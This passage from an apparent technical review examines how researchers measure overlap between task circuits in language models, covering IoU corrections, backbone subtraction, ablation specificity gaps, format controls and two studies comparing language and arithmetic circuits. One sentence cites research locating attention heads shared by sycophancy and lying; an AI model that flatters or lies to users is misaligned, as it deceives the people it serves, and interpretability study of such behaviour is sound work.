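The last row shows that all six real circuits share 3 heads and 14 MLP blocks. The circuit with the fewest MLP blocks has about 16, so they could not share many more than 14. In Gemma 2 2B, much of the overlap was unavoidable because the model has few MLP blocks, but here the six circuits contain the same blocks far more consistently than they would by chance.

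Li and Subramani report only the units that all six circuits contain. Counts of the units that appear in fewer circuits would show how sharp the boundary is. If many units appear in all six circuits and hardly any in four or five, the backbone is a distinct group. If the counts fall gradually from six circuits to five to four, the line between the backbone and other units is arbitrary.

Requiring a unit to be in every circuit is also sensitive to noise. Suppose a unit matters to every task, but noise in the data keeps it out of 5% of circuits. Its chance of appearing in all the circuits is 74% with 6 tasks and 36% with 20. With many tasks, it is more sensible to require a unit to be in, say, 90% of circuits. With six tasks, the next threshold below 100% is 83%, or five of the six circuits.

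### How the tasks and the cutoff change the result

Adding tasks can only shrink the set of components that every circuit contains. In Llama 3.2 3B, two circuits share about 30 components on average, but all six share 17. A seventh task might remove several more, especially if it were unlike the other six, which all have short answers.

Similar tasks can make a specialised component look general. Half of Li and Subramani's tasks are multiple-choice questions, so a head that only selects answer labels could appear in 50% of the circuits. Averaging within each family of tasks first, then giving addition, logic, IOI and multiple choice equal weight, would lower that head's figure to 25%.

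A set of tasks with only one answer format causes the same problem. If every task in a study required a rating, the nine heads found only in Gemma-3-12B's rating circuit could appear to be part of the backbone. Adding one task with a different format could show that they are not.

The cutoff can change the result just as much. In Gemma 2 2B, no component is in all six EAP-IG circuits at the 1% cutoff, because Addition's circuit has almost nothing in common with the others. At 10%, any two circuits share most of their components. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average example's circuit at the 30% cutoff contains between 23 and 28 of the 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task, so almost every block would count as part of the backbone.

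When each task's circuit consists of its top $k$ units, a unit is in every circuit exactly when its worst rank on any task is $k$ or better. For example, a unit ranked 3rd, 10th and 45th on three tasks enters all three circuits once $k$ reaches 45. Sorting the units by worst rank therefore gives the backbone at every cutoff, and shows whether its size levels off or keeps growing with $k$.

Circuits can share MLP blocks without sharing many neurons. The 14 blocks common to all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B contain 114,688 neurons. But at the same cutoff, Addition's neuron circuit shares only 51 neurons on average with each other task's circuit, so at most about 51 can be in all six. The consensus threshold lowers this number too, but the tasks may still use mostly different neurons within the same blocks.

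## Separating shared task machinery from parts that every task needs

Two circuits can overlap because their tasks have something in common, or only because both contain the backbone, the parts that every task needs. Researchers can try to distinguish these cases by excluding the backbone from the overlap count, ablating one task's circuit and testing the model on other tasks, adding control tasks with the same format, or comparing what a shared component does in each task. Each method can mislead, so a claim of shared machinery is safer when more than one supports it.

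### Taking the backbone out of the count

Let $Q$ be the set of backbone units. The corrected IoU leaves them out of both the intersection and the union:

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\lvert (A \cap B) \setminus Q \rvert}{\lvert (A \cup B) \setminus Q \rvert}$$

Li and Subramani's six EAP-IG circuits for Llama 3.2 3B all share 17 components at the 10% cutoff. Treating these as the backbone subtracts 17 from the numerator and denominator of each pair's overlap fraction. The table lists each task's average overlap with the other five.

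| Task | Shared | In either | IoU | Shared, no backbone | In either, no backbone | Corrected IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 89 | 0.29 | 9 | 72 | 0.13 |
| IOI | 28 | 90 | 0.31 | 11 | 73 | 0.15 |
| Boolean Logic | 29 | 91 | 0.32 | 12 | 74 | 0.16 |
| CopyColors | 32 | 86 | 0.37 | 15 | 69 | 0.22 |
| ARC Challenge | 32 | 82 | 0.39 | 15 | 65 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy | 34 | 81 | 0.42 | 17 | 64 | 0.27 |

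These IoUs are calculated from published averages and do not appear in the paper. A ratio of average counts can differ slightly from the average IoU of individual pairs.

Removing the same units from both the intersection and the union lowers any IoU that is less than 1, so the drop alone is uninformative. The correction is useful for comparing how much overlap different pairs keep. The two ARC tasks have an IoU of at least 0.76, which for circuits of this size means at least 48 shared components, and their corrected IoU is still at least 0.67. ARC Easy's average IoU with the other four tasks is at most about 0.36 before the correction and 0.20 after it.

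Some of the overlap that remains after the correction can still be generic. Addition still shares 9 components with a typical task, and about 4 of these are MLP blocks. Addition's circuit contains every MLP block, so it necessarily shares any that appear in the other task's circuit.

Subtraction fails when the comparison tasks are too similar, because specialised components then count as backbone. With six multiple-choice tasks, the correction would probably remove the heads that select an answer label, even though they are task machinery that all six share. With only two tasks, the backbone is the whole intersection, so the corrected IoU is always zero. A fairer version defines the backbone separately for each pair, using only the circuits of the other tasks.

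The correction also works on whole units. Removing an MLP block removes any neurons inside it that only the two tasks in question use.

### Weighting units by rarity

A softer alternative keeps every unit but gives common ones less weight. If $T$ is the number of tasks and $t_u$ the number of circuits that contain unit $u$, the weight can be

$$w_u = \log \frac{T}{t_u}$$

The weighted IoU is the total weight of the units that two circuits share, divided by the total weight of the units that appear in at least one of them. With six tasks, a unit in all six circuits has a weight of 0, a unit in five has 0.18, a unit in two has 1.10 and a unit in only one has 1.79. Because the weight falls gradually as more circuits contain a unit, no cutoff is needed to decide which units belong to the backbone.

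The drawback of this weighting is that a unit found in only one circuit gets the largest weight, and such a unit can only lower the overlap. Noise tends to add these units, so noisy circuits will look more distinct than they are.

*CASS* (2026), a method for merging models, uses scores instead of counts. For each task, it selects the 20% of attention heads whose contribution most exceeds their own average. The selected heads overlap little for many pairs of tasks, but moderately for coding and mathematics.

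Part of that low overlap follows from the method. If the average covers the same tasks, a head's deviations from it add up to zero, so no head can be above average on all of them. With two tasks, a head above average on one must be below average on the other, so the overlap would be zero for any model. Scores like these are useful for finding specialised heads, but they are a poor measure of how much two tasks share.

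### Ablating another task's circuit

If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should harm that task more than removing some other task's circuit would. Li and Subramani tested this by setting the output of every unit in a circuit to zero and measuring accuracy on all six tasks. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy that task A loses when they ablate task B's circuit. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for A is

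$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If a task loses 70 points without its own circuit and an average of 40 points without another task's circuit, its gap is 30. The table shows the average gap over all six tasks and five models, for circuits at the 10% cutoff. The last column comes from a second version of the experiment, which replaces each unit's activation with its average over the task's corrupted prompts.

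| Circuits | Gap with zeros (points) | Gap with averages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Neuron circuits are specific by this measure, but component circuits are not. RelP's figure of 5.4 comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The other three models have gaps between −1.0 and 1.1.

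A gap near zero can mean that ablating each circuit lowers accuracy by the same amount, or that ablating them doesn't lower it at all. For example, ablating the neuron circuit for IOI leaves IOI accuracy unchanged, so there is no loss to compare. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B got only 51% of the Boolean Logic problems right, where guessing would give 50%, so no ablation could have shown much of an effect. The two accuracy losses used to calculate the gap should therefore be reported with it.

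The choice of comparison tasks matters here as it does for subtraction. ARC Easy is a comparison task for ARC Challenge, and vice versa. Because their circuits are so similar, each lowers the other's gap, even if both circuits are specific to multiple-choice science questions.

Circuit size also affects the gap. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuit for CopyColors is more than five times the average size of the other tasks' circuits. Removing more neurons will usually do more harm, so some of the CopyColors gap may be due to size. The ARC Challenge circuit is about a fifteenth of the average size of the others, so its gap is probably too small. One remedy is to subtract the loss caused by removing a random set of the same number of neurons from each accuracy loss.

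### Ablating the shared and exclusive parts separately

A circuit that mostly overlaps with others may still contain a small, unique part that does the task-specific work. To look for such parts, Li and Subramani took the component circuits for each pair of tasks, A and B, and split them into a shared core, the components found only in A's circuit, and the components found only in B's. They ablated each set separately and measured accuracy on A and on the other tasks.

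Ablating the shared core caused the largest loss on every task except Addition. Ablating the components found only in one task's circuit usually damaged other tasks at least as much as that task, and for Boolean Logic, IOI and CopyColors it had little effect even on that task. The exception was Addition, where ablating these components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

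Scoring could exaggerate this contrast. A model that can no longer solve the problems but still answers in the right format will get a quarter of four-option questions and half of true-or-false questions right, but almost no sums. If Llama 3.2 3B were reduced to guessing, it would lose about 58% of its accuracy on the other five tasks on average, assuming that a guess on IOI picks one of the two names. The observed average loss was only 25%, so scoring alone does not explain why Addition stands out.

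Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive components of the other tasks are either noise or parts that help with the task but cannot support it alone. The definition of "exclusive" may also explain the result. In this experiment, a task's circuit contained only components that appeared in the circuits of all 1,000 examples. A component found in all 1,000 examples of one task and 999 of another therefore counts as exclusive to the first. These sets can include many components that both tasks use, and ablating them would naturally harm both. A stricter definition would require an exclusive component to appear in few of the other task's examples, for instance fewer than 10%.

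Ablation can also miss shared machinery when the model has a substitute for it. Pandey reports that, in the largest models, the heads shared by sycophancy and lying were enough to produce the behaviour but not uniquely necessary for it.

### When a circuit contains most of the MLP blocks

Li and Subramani's random control for ablation has to come from outside the circuit. It can therefore fully match the circuit's mix of attention heads and MLP blocks only if the circuit contains at most half of the model's MLP blocks. The published circuit sizes imply that no EAP-IG circuit at the 10% cutoff meets this condition in any of the five models. The Addition circuit leaves no MLP blocks for the control in Llama 3.2 3B and about one in Qwen3 4B.

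The random sets must therefore contain fewer MLP blocks than the circuits they are compared with. Some of the extra damage from ablating a circuit may come from how many MLP blocks are removed rather than which ones.

A control drawn from the whole model would still be nearly the same set as the Addition circuit, because any 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 blocks include at least 22 of the circuit's 24. A lower cutoff helps because, at 5%, each circuit in this model leaves at least 14 blocks for the control.

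The specificity gap needs no random control, but it has a related problem. Lad and colleagues found that models usually still work after losing one layer, unless it is the first. Removing 20 of 26 MLP blocks is far more drastic and may break any task. If so, a gap near zero in the Gemma models is weak evidence about whether the tasks share machinery. Ablating random sets of 20 blocks would settle this. If every such set destroys performance on all six tasks, the 10% circuits are too large for the test.

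The version with average activations rules out the explanation that the zeros themselves broke the model. Across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit, the accuracy losses under the two versions had a correlation of 0.97. However, replacing 20 blocks with averages still removes nearly everything those blocks compute about a particular prompt, so the check does not show that the model could work without them.

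At the 1% cutoff, the Addition circuit is specific to addition in most models. From 5% upwards, nearly all EAP-IG component circuits have gaps close to zero, so the lack of specificity is not confined to circuits with 20 blocks. However, even the 5% circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain over a third of the blocks.

### Control tasks with the same format

Two tasks can share machinery for reading a prompt or writing an answer without sharing the step the researcher is studying. A control task should have the same format as both tasks but not require that step. If the two tasks' circuits overlap no more with each other than with the control's circuit, the shared format is enough to explain their overlap.

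CopyColors can serve as a control for the two ARC tasks because it is also multiple choice but needs no scientific knowledge. Li and Subramani found IoUs of 0.46 to 0.86 between its RelP component circuits and those for ARC, compared with an average of about 0.38 over all pairs of tasks. A high IoU between two ARC circuits is therefore weak evidence of shared scientific knowledge. CopyColors also shares ARC's style of corruption, so we cannot use it to determine how much of the overlap comes from that style.

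Pandey counts a head as common to sycophancy and lying only if it ranks near the top for both tasks when they use different questions. This prevents overlap from a shared topic, but not from a shared format. Pandey's control task does more to address overlap from format. It shared far fewer top heads with sycophancy than lying did.

### Shared reasoning or a shared answer

The answer itself can be the common element. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied how Pythia-410M weighs evidence. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and they measured how the model's preference between two answer words, neither of them correct, changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They then searched for small sets of attention heads that removed this change when ablated and reproduced it when patched.

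The next test of the heads used ordinary language. The prompt contained 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and a question about whether one state had more support than the other. The two state words appeared equally often, so the model could not answer by counting them. It answered correctly 77.2% of the time. Ablating eight heads chosen using only symbolic prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads chosen on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2 points.

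The symbolic task and the language task rely on some of the same heads. But both tasks also end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from this result whether the shared heads process the evidence or the answer. It would help to test a third task that has a yes-or-no answer but nothing to count, such as deciding whether a word names an animal. If the same eight heads mattered as much there, they would probably be processing the answer.

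Another experiment in the same study suggests that the answer words matter a good deal. The researchers kept the symbols, changed the answer words from "various" and "successful" to another pair, and selected the heads again. The average IoU between the new and original sets was 0.61 for "yes" and "no", 0.39 for "A" and "B", and 0.24 for "cat" and "dog". When the symbols were in random order, repeating the selection with the same answer words sometimes gave an IoU as low as 0.56. The difference for "yes" and "no" may therefore be mostly noise, but the IoU for "cat" and "dog" is much too low to be explained that way. The original heads also accounted for 77% of the effect with "yes" and "no", but only 38% with "cat" and "dog".

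Varying content and task independently can separate shared content from shared answer processing. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) does this for factual knowledge. It finds the components responsible for one fact on one task, then tests how ablating them affects the same fact on other tasks and other facts on the same task. Ablating a single store for the fact would damage that fact on every task, while ablating components that read out the task's answers would damage every fact on that task. The damage was mostly limited to the original fact on the original task, which fits neither explanation.

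The components for the same fact on different tasks had IoUs of only about 0.00 to 0.06, even when the method did not force them to differ. But trained masks can also have low overlap because training settles on different components each time. The ablation results are better evidence against a shared store. If the tasks shared one, ablating the components for one task should have damaged the same fact on the others.

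### The same computation in different formats

The reverse control keeps the computation the same and changes the format. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 arithmetic problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The circuit for each format was the top 1% of MLP neurons. The average IoU with the circuit for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random sets of this size would have an IoU of 0.005.

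The overlap is far above chance, but even the English and digit circuits share only about a quarter of their neurons. A researcher who saw an IoU of 0.1 between two tasks in different formats could easily conclude that the model solves them differently, though the tasks here are the same sums written in different formats.

They are not a perfect control because the models often fail on the problems in words. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, 36% for English words, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian. De Varda and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on the answer the model actually gave, right or wrong. The Italian circuits therefore mostly describe how models produce wrong answers, and the overlap may be low partly because the models are not doing the addition. A cleaner test would use only problems that a model solves in both formats.

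### What a shared head does in each task

A head can be in both circuits and still send different information in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this by converting each head's output into the vocabulary tokens it most promotes. It found heads whose output names the task instead of the answer, which it calls lexical task heads. On a prompt that asks for the capital of Japan, for example, some heads promote "cities" and its variants.

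A head counts as a lexical task head for a style of prompt if, on at least 10% of those prompts, at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words that describe the task. The study covered 17 tasks and two styles, one with a written instruction and the other with solved examples. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both styles.

Head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" when the task is to name a capital, whether the prompt gives an instruction or examples. When the task is to name the maker of a product, it promotes "companies". An overlap score would count the head as shared both between the two prompt formats and between the two tasks, although its output differs between the tasks.

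Yang and colleagues confirmed with patching that the difference affects the model's behaviour. They started from a prompt that gave only a country, such as "Japan:", and no task. They replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with the heads' average outputs on other prompts. Averages from prompts about capitals raised accuracy at naming the capital, and prompts with instructions worked about as well as prompts with examples. Averages from a related task, naming the country's currency, did not have this effect, even though related tasks share many of these heads.

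The same test works for any shared component. The researcher averages the component's output over prompts for task A, inserts that average while the model runs on prompts for task B, and checks whether the model can still do B. If it can, the component is sending interchangeable information in both tasks. The researcher should also insert an average from other B prompts for comparison, since averaging alone may reduce performance.

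The lexical method also has limits. The lexical task heads account for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. The researchers wrote the word lists themselves, although lists from several language models led to similar heads. The method misses any head that represents the task in a form that does not translate into words.

### Changing only the instruction

Comparisons of roles are most convincing when the two prompts are nearly identical. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models the same three facts about a small graph, such as "A → B is present", and changed only the question. One question was whether a path runs from A through B to C, and another was whether there is a direct edge from A to C. The answer format also stayed the same, so neither it nor the facts can explain a difference between the tasks.

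The researchers slightly changed the output of one head and measured the effect later in the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-edge question more than doubled one early head's influence on a later head, while the same early head's influence on a later point in the residual stream fell by about a fifth. The pattern of influence changed somewhat in all five models.

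In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they also changed the task without changing the text. The prompt asked whether the edge in fact 1 was present, and an edit to the model's early activations made the model answer about fact 2 instead. The edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for opposite answers, while random edits never switched it. Two heads that the researchers followed shifted from responding mainly to fact 1 to responding mainly to fact 2. In Gemma, fact 2's share of their response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points.

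These two heads contribute little to the answer. Restoring either one to its original output, with the edit still in place, undid less than 2% of the edit's effect. They show that a head's role can change with the task, but not how the model switches tasks.

Mohapatra and Bassett also compared influence with importance, meaning how much replacing a component's output with its average worsens the answer. In the four models where they measured both, influence patterns changed more between tasks than importance patterns, so a circuit ranked by importance could look the same on two tasks while its parts interact differently. But one late point in the residual stream dominated the importance scores. When they compared only the three heads, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two.

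Whether two roles count as the same also depends on how one describes them. The head that promotes "cities" in one task and "companies" in another has different outputs, but in both tasks it promotes the word for the type of answer. The heads in the graph experiment could likewise be following a single rule of passing on whichever fact the question asks about. Two tasks might therefore share a general operation but apply it to different content. A study that calls a component's role shared should state whether this refers only to the operation or also to the content.

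### Reuse as a finding

Li and Subramani also present an argument against treating overlap as a fault. Calling a circuit unspecific assumes that each task should have its own circuit. Training may instead favour general operations that serve many tasks, such as finding a relevant item in the prompt or linking a name to an object, and this could be how models generalise to new problems. The shared core would then be a finding worth studying for its own sake, and researchers would lose it by subtracting it.

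The arithmetic study supports a version of this view. Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. These correlations could arise simply because better models have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

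The evidence from individual problems is stronger because it compares problems within one model. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. In 12 of the 13 models, the total was significantly higher for English problems that the model solved than for those it got wrong. The model almost always failed when the total was low, but a high total only made success more likely. The researchers caution that they measured which neurons the formats share, not what those neurons compute.

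This is evidence that reusing the same neurons is associated with solving the same kind of problem in a new format. It does not show that the MLP blocks common to addition and science questions help either task to generalise, or that the useful neurons are specific to arithmetic. A circuit for an unrelated task, such as completing a list of names, would help to test whether those neurons are specific to arithmetic. If the neurons common to the digit and English circuits also appeared in that circuit, the overlap might predict accuracy because it reflects general processing. If they did not, the case for reusable arithmetic machinery would be much stronger.

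## Two studies of language and reasoning circuits, checked step by step

Two teams recently studied a question from neuroscience, whether language has its own mechanisms, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found no single network for grammatical tasks in language models, while the other concluded that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits. Both teams used EAP-IG, edge IoU and cross-task faithfulness, and published enough figures for readers to check much of the reasoning.

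### Form and function

The first study, which compared nine tasks in GPT-2 small, is *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* It appeared online in March 2025 and in the journal *Computational Linguistics* a year later. Some regions of the human brain respond to language but not to mathematics or computer code. The researchers looked for a similar split in language models between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation).

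Five tasks test form: subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, choosing between "never" and "ever", naming a word's category, and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". Five test function: IOI, remembering which object is in which box, naming an object's colour, year completion, and naming a country's capital. The reverse capital task serves as a near-duplicate of the last one. The team found a circuit for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used 500 examples per task and kept the shortest list of top edges that reached 85% faithfulness.

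| Pair of tasks | Median edge IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The median IoU over all pairs was 0.11. The two capital tasks had an IoU of 0.43, and the pairs among IOI, the box task and the colour task averaged 0.27, perhaps because all three tasks require keeping track of a situation. When the researchers clustered the tasks by IoU, the clusters mixed formal and functional tasks.

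All the functional tasks were given as text, so their circuits might have contained the circuits for formal tasks. To check this, the team added two tasks without sentences, one on simple sums and one on repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these two tasks had an average IoU of 0.09 with those for formal tasks, so overlap did not depend on the functional task being written in English.

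Clustering by transfer instead put all five formal tasks in one group. The researchers therefore concluded that formal circuits resemble each other in what they can do, although there is no single formal region. They regard transfer as a valid measure of shared mechanism alongside overlap, because important edges affect it more than marginal ones. They also tried weighted overlap scores in pilot experiments, but these were nearly the same for every pair, probably because EAP-IG estimates the size of an edge's effect poorly.

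### Language and arithmetic

Kisako and colleagues (October 2026) compared ten tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Qwen3. Three controls separate the skill a task needs from the symbols in its prompt:

- **Digits or number words.** The model calculates "2 * 1 + 3" or "two times one plus three".
- **Calculating or spelling out.** The model gets the same expressions but only converts them from digits to words, or from words to digits.
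- **Parsing expressions or sentences.** The model names the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5", or the head word of the lowest constituent in "many students study", which is "students".

The other tasks are word problems, agreement, pronouns and word categories. The main cutoff was the top 2.5% of edges. The team also tried the top 5% and the smallest circuit with self-faithfulness above 0.85, and showed those results for Qwen3 8B.

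Edge IoUs were generally low, but relatively high between the two calculation tasks and between the two spelling tasks. The paper shows the values only as heatmaps, but an earlier conference paper that was not peer-reviewed, *大規模言語モデル内における文法回路と計算回路の重なり* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), gives averages for four of the models at the 2.5% cutoff. The earlier paper used different parsing prompts and counted the spelling tasks as language. IoU averaged 0.27 to 0.30 between arithmetic tasks and 0.22 to 0.24 between arithmetic and non-arithmetic tasks. Transfer, divided by the target task's own faithfulness, averaged 0.67 to 0.77 between arithmetic tasks and 0.36 to 0.41 between arithmetic and non-arithmetic tasks.

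The averages below come from the October paper's lists of transfer scores for every pair of tasks. They are not divided by the target's own faithfulness. "Language" means agreement, pronouns and word categories, and "calculation" means both number formats.

| Circuit and target task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation on itself | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
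| Calculation on the other number format | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Spelling on calculation | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Language on calculation | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Calculation on language | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Language on another language task | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Sentence parsing on spelling | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
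| Sentence parsing on language | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

In the first control, calculation circuits transferred between digits and number words almost without loss, so the symbols in the prompt do not determine the circuit.

The second control was less decisive. Spelling circuits recovered 63 to 83% as much of the calculation as the calculation circuits did, even though spelling requires no arithmetic. The surplus edges in fixed-size circuits may account for part of this. The spelling task is also easier than it looks because only the first token of the answer is scored, so turning "2 * 12 + 3" into words only requires writing "two".

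Calculation circuits were of little use for language tasks. But language circuits did about as well on calculation as on other language tasks in the two larger Qwen models, and only slightly worse on calculation in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma. Llama was the only model in which language circuits clearly did better on language tasks than on calculation.

Sentence parsing doesn't fit a grouping by domain either. In every model, the parsing circuit transferred better to converting numbers than to agreement, pronouns or word categories. A plausible reason is that both tasks require the model to pick an item out of the prompt and write it down, either unchanged or in another notation.

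### What the papers report

| Check | Formal and functional tasks | Language and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Edges, then nodes and neurons | Edges |
| Cutoff | 85% faithfulness | Top 2.5% in all models; two other rules for Qwen3 8B |
| Circuit sizes | Average for each task | Fixed at 2.5% or 5%; not given for the 0.85 rule |
| Chance | Uniform hypergeometric test | Not reported |
| Self-overlap | Not reported | Not reported |
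| Backbone | Reported, but the figures are inconsistent | Suggested, not measured |
| Transfer | Medians and clusters | Every pair, at 2.5% |

### Unit, cutoff and size

In the formal–functional study, the average agreement circuit has 0.71% of the model's edges, while the average colour circuit has 3.00%. Two circuits of these sizes can have an IoU of at most 0.24. If they had the median IoU of 0.11, about half of the agreement circuit would lie inside the colour circuit. If two circuits of equal size had the same IoU, each would share about 20% of its edges with the other. The same IoU can therefore reflect quite different degrees of overlap, so interpreting any one pair requires knowing the circuit sizes.

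The researchers also computed recall, which closely tracked circuit size. Most other circuits contained much of the small agreement and pronoun circuits, while the large circuit for word categories covered many functional circuits. The researchers did not vary the 85% threshold and acknowledge that another value could change the results.

With the top 2.5% of edges, every circuit has the same size, so size differences don't limit the IoU. But a fixed size is too small for some tasks and too large for others. In Qwen3 8B, the 2.5% circuits for agreement, pronouns and word categories all have a faithfulness above 0.9, while those for calculation are at about 0.6. If faithfulness rises with size, the calculation circuits need more than 2.5% of edges to meet the 0.85 rule, and the language circuits can meet it with fewer. This size difference lowers the highest possible IoU between the two domains,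 but not necessarily within them. Some of the clearer separation that Kisako and colleagues saw under this rule could therefore be due to circuit size, which could be checked using the edge counts.

The first team repeated their analysis on nodes and neurons. IoUs stayed low, but formal tasks grouped together even more clearly in the transfer test. The team uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a component's output to the residual stream, while Li and Subramani use it to mean an MLP neuron, so the neuron overlaps in the two studies are not comparable.

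### Chance and self-overlap

The formal–functional study reports that nearly all of its edge overlaps are significant under a uniform hypergeometric test. This is easy to confirm, because two random circuits that each contain 3% of the edges would have an IoU of only 0.015. The researchers note that significance depends on how one models a random circuit, and a uniform null doesn't account for connected paths or the tendency to select MLP blocks.

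Chance overlap matters more for the node circuits, which contain about 25% of the model's nodes on average. Two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of 0.14, which is higher than the median the team found for edges. A low node IoU may therefore be no higher than chance.

For the second study, the IoU expected by chance is 0.013 at the 2.5% cutoff and 0.026 at 5%. The averages in the Japanese paper are about 18 to 24 times the 0.013 figure, for both language and arithmetic. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* is a good example of how to report chance overlap. It plots the edge IoU between tasks at each layer alongside a random-edge baseline, so readers can see where the overlap exceeds chance.

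Neither team ran circuit discovery separately on two halves of the data, but the two capital tasks in the first study offer a rough substitute. Their circuits have an IoU of 0.43, and two circuits for either task alone would probably overlap at least that much. If other circuits are about as stable, noise cannot account for most of the gap between 0.43 and the median of 0.11. Noise could account for the difference between 0.15 for formal pairs and 0.11 for the rest, since formal circuits may be more stable.

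The missing measurement would take a modest amount of compute. Kisako and colleagues needed about 5 GPU-hours to score the edges for one task in one model. Scoring two halves of the same data should take about as long in total, so ten tasks would take about 50 GPU-hours. The full transfer test took 20 GPU-hours per model.

### The backbone

In the formal–functional study, every MLP block appeared in every circuit. Almost all the edges common to every circuit linked MLP blocks, and these edges were spread across the full depth of the model. The overlap therefore did not come only from early layers that process the input.

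The researchers then removed this shared network. They report that every circuit shrank to half its size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Removing edges that all circuits share could not produce both results. If such edges made up at least half of every circuit, any two circuits would have had an IoU of at least 1/3 before the removal.

The fall from 0.11 to 0.10 implies a much smaller backbone. For two circuits of equal size with the median IoU, the fall corresponds to removing a tenth of their shared edges, or 2% of each circuit. The number of available edges also suggests a small backbone, because the 32 MLP blocks in Llama 3 8B have only 496 edges between them, less than a tenth of the number in an average-sized agreement circuit.

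The team may have removed every edge that touches an MLP block, including those found in only one circuit. That could halve the circuits and barely change the IoU, but the remaining edges would then overlap almost as much as the complete circuits do. On either reading, the small drop in IoU does not support the paper's statement that the MLP backbone accounts for most of the overlap.

Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small set of influential edges serves several tasks, but they did not identify it. The size of this set could change the conclusion. In Qwen3 8B, the average IoUs in the Japanese paper imply that two arithmetic circuits share about 44% of their edges, while an arithmetic and a non-arithmetic circuit share about 38%. If that 38% consisted of the same edges in every circuit, removing them would reduce the average IoU to about 0.05 between arithmetic circuits and to zero between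 arithmetic and non-arithmetic circuits. If no edges were common to all the circuits, the IoUs would stay at 0.28 and 0.24. The published averages are consistent with both cases, so distinguishing between them requires the lists of edges.

### Transfer

The first team's transfer scores are too low to show that formal circuits can perform each other's tasks. On subject-verb agreement, a circuit with no preference between singular and plural scores about 0.5. At the median score of 0.11, the model would still favour the wrong verb, 78% as strongly as it usually favours the right one. A typical circuit taken from another task fails on a task like this, even if it fails less badly when that other task is also formal.

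The clusters are better evidence than the medians. There are 462 ways to choose five of the 11 tasks, and a clustering tree of 11 tasks can contain at most two groups of five. If the formal label were irrelevant, the chance that the five formal tasks would form such a group would be at most 2 in 462. This doesn't show why they group together, because the team clustered tasks by how well each circuit performed them, and two tasks could end up close because most circuits did equally badly on both.

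The same baseline problem affects the second study. Each calculation prompt has another expression as its corrupted version, so a circuit that favours neither answer should again score about 0.5. At the 2.5% cutoff, the calculation circuits score only slightly above this on their own task in four models, and below it in Gemma, so failed transfer to or from them is weak evidence about how the models calculate.

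The parsing comparison is the one most weakened by a circuit's poor performance on its own task. The expression-parsing circuit scores only 0.24 to 0.57 on expression parsing. The agreement circuit, which should be unrelated to the order of calculation, scores 0.22 to 0.42 on the same task. The sentence-parsing circuit scores −0.04 to 0.18 on it, the lowest of all ten circuits in every model. This fits Kisako and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of parsing do not share a circuit. But because the expression-parsing circuit works so poorly on its own task, the comparison cannot rule out that they share some components.

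Part of the difficulty is again that only the first token is scored, so "2" counts as correct when the answer is "2 * 5". When the team scored complete answers in Qwen3 8B, the agreement, pronoun and category circuits did worse on parsing expressions, so their earlier scores had probably overstated how much of the task they could do. The team did not search for new circuits using complete answers, though doing so might have produced a better parsing circuit.

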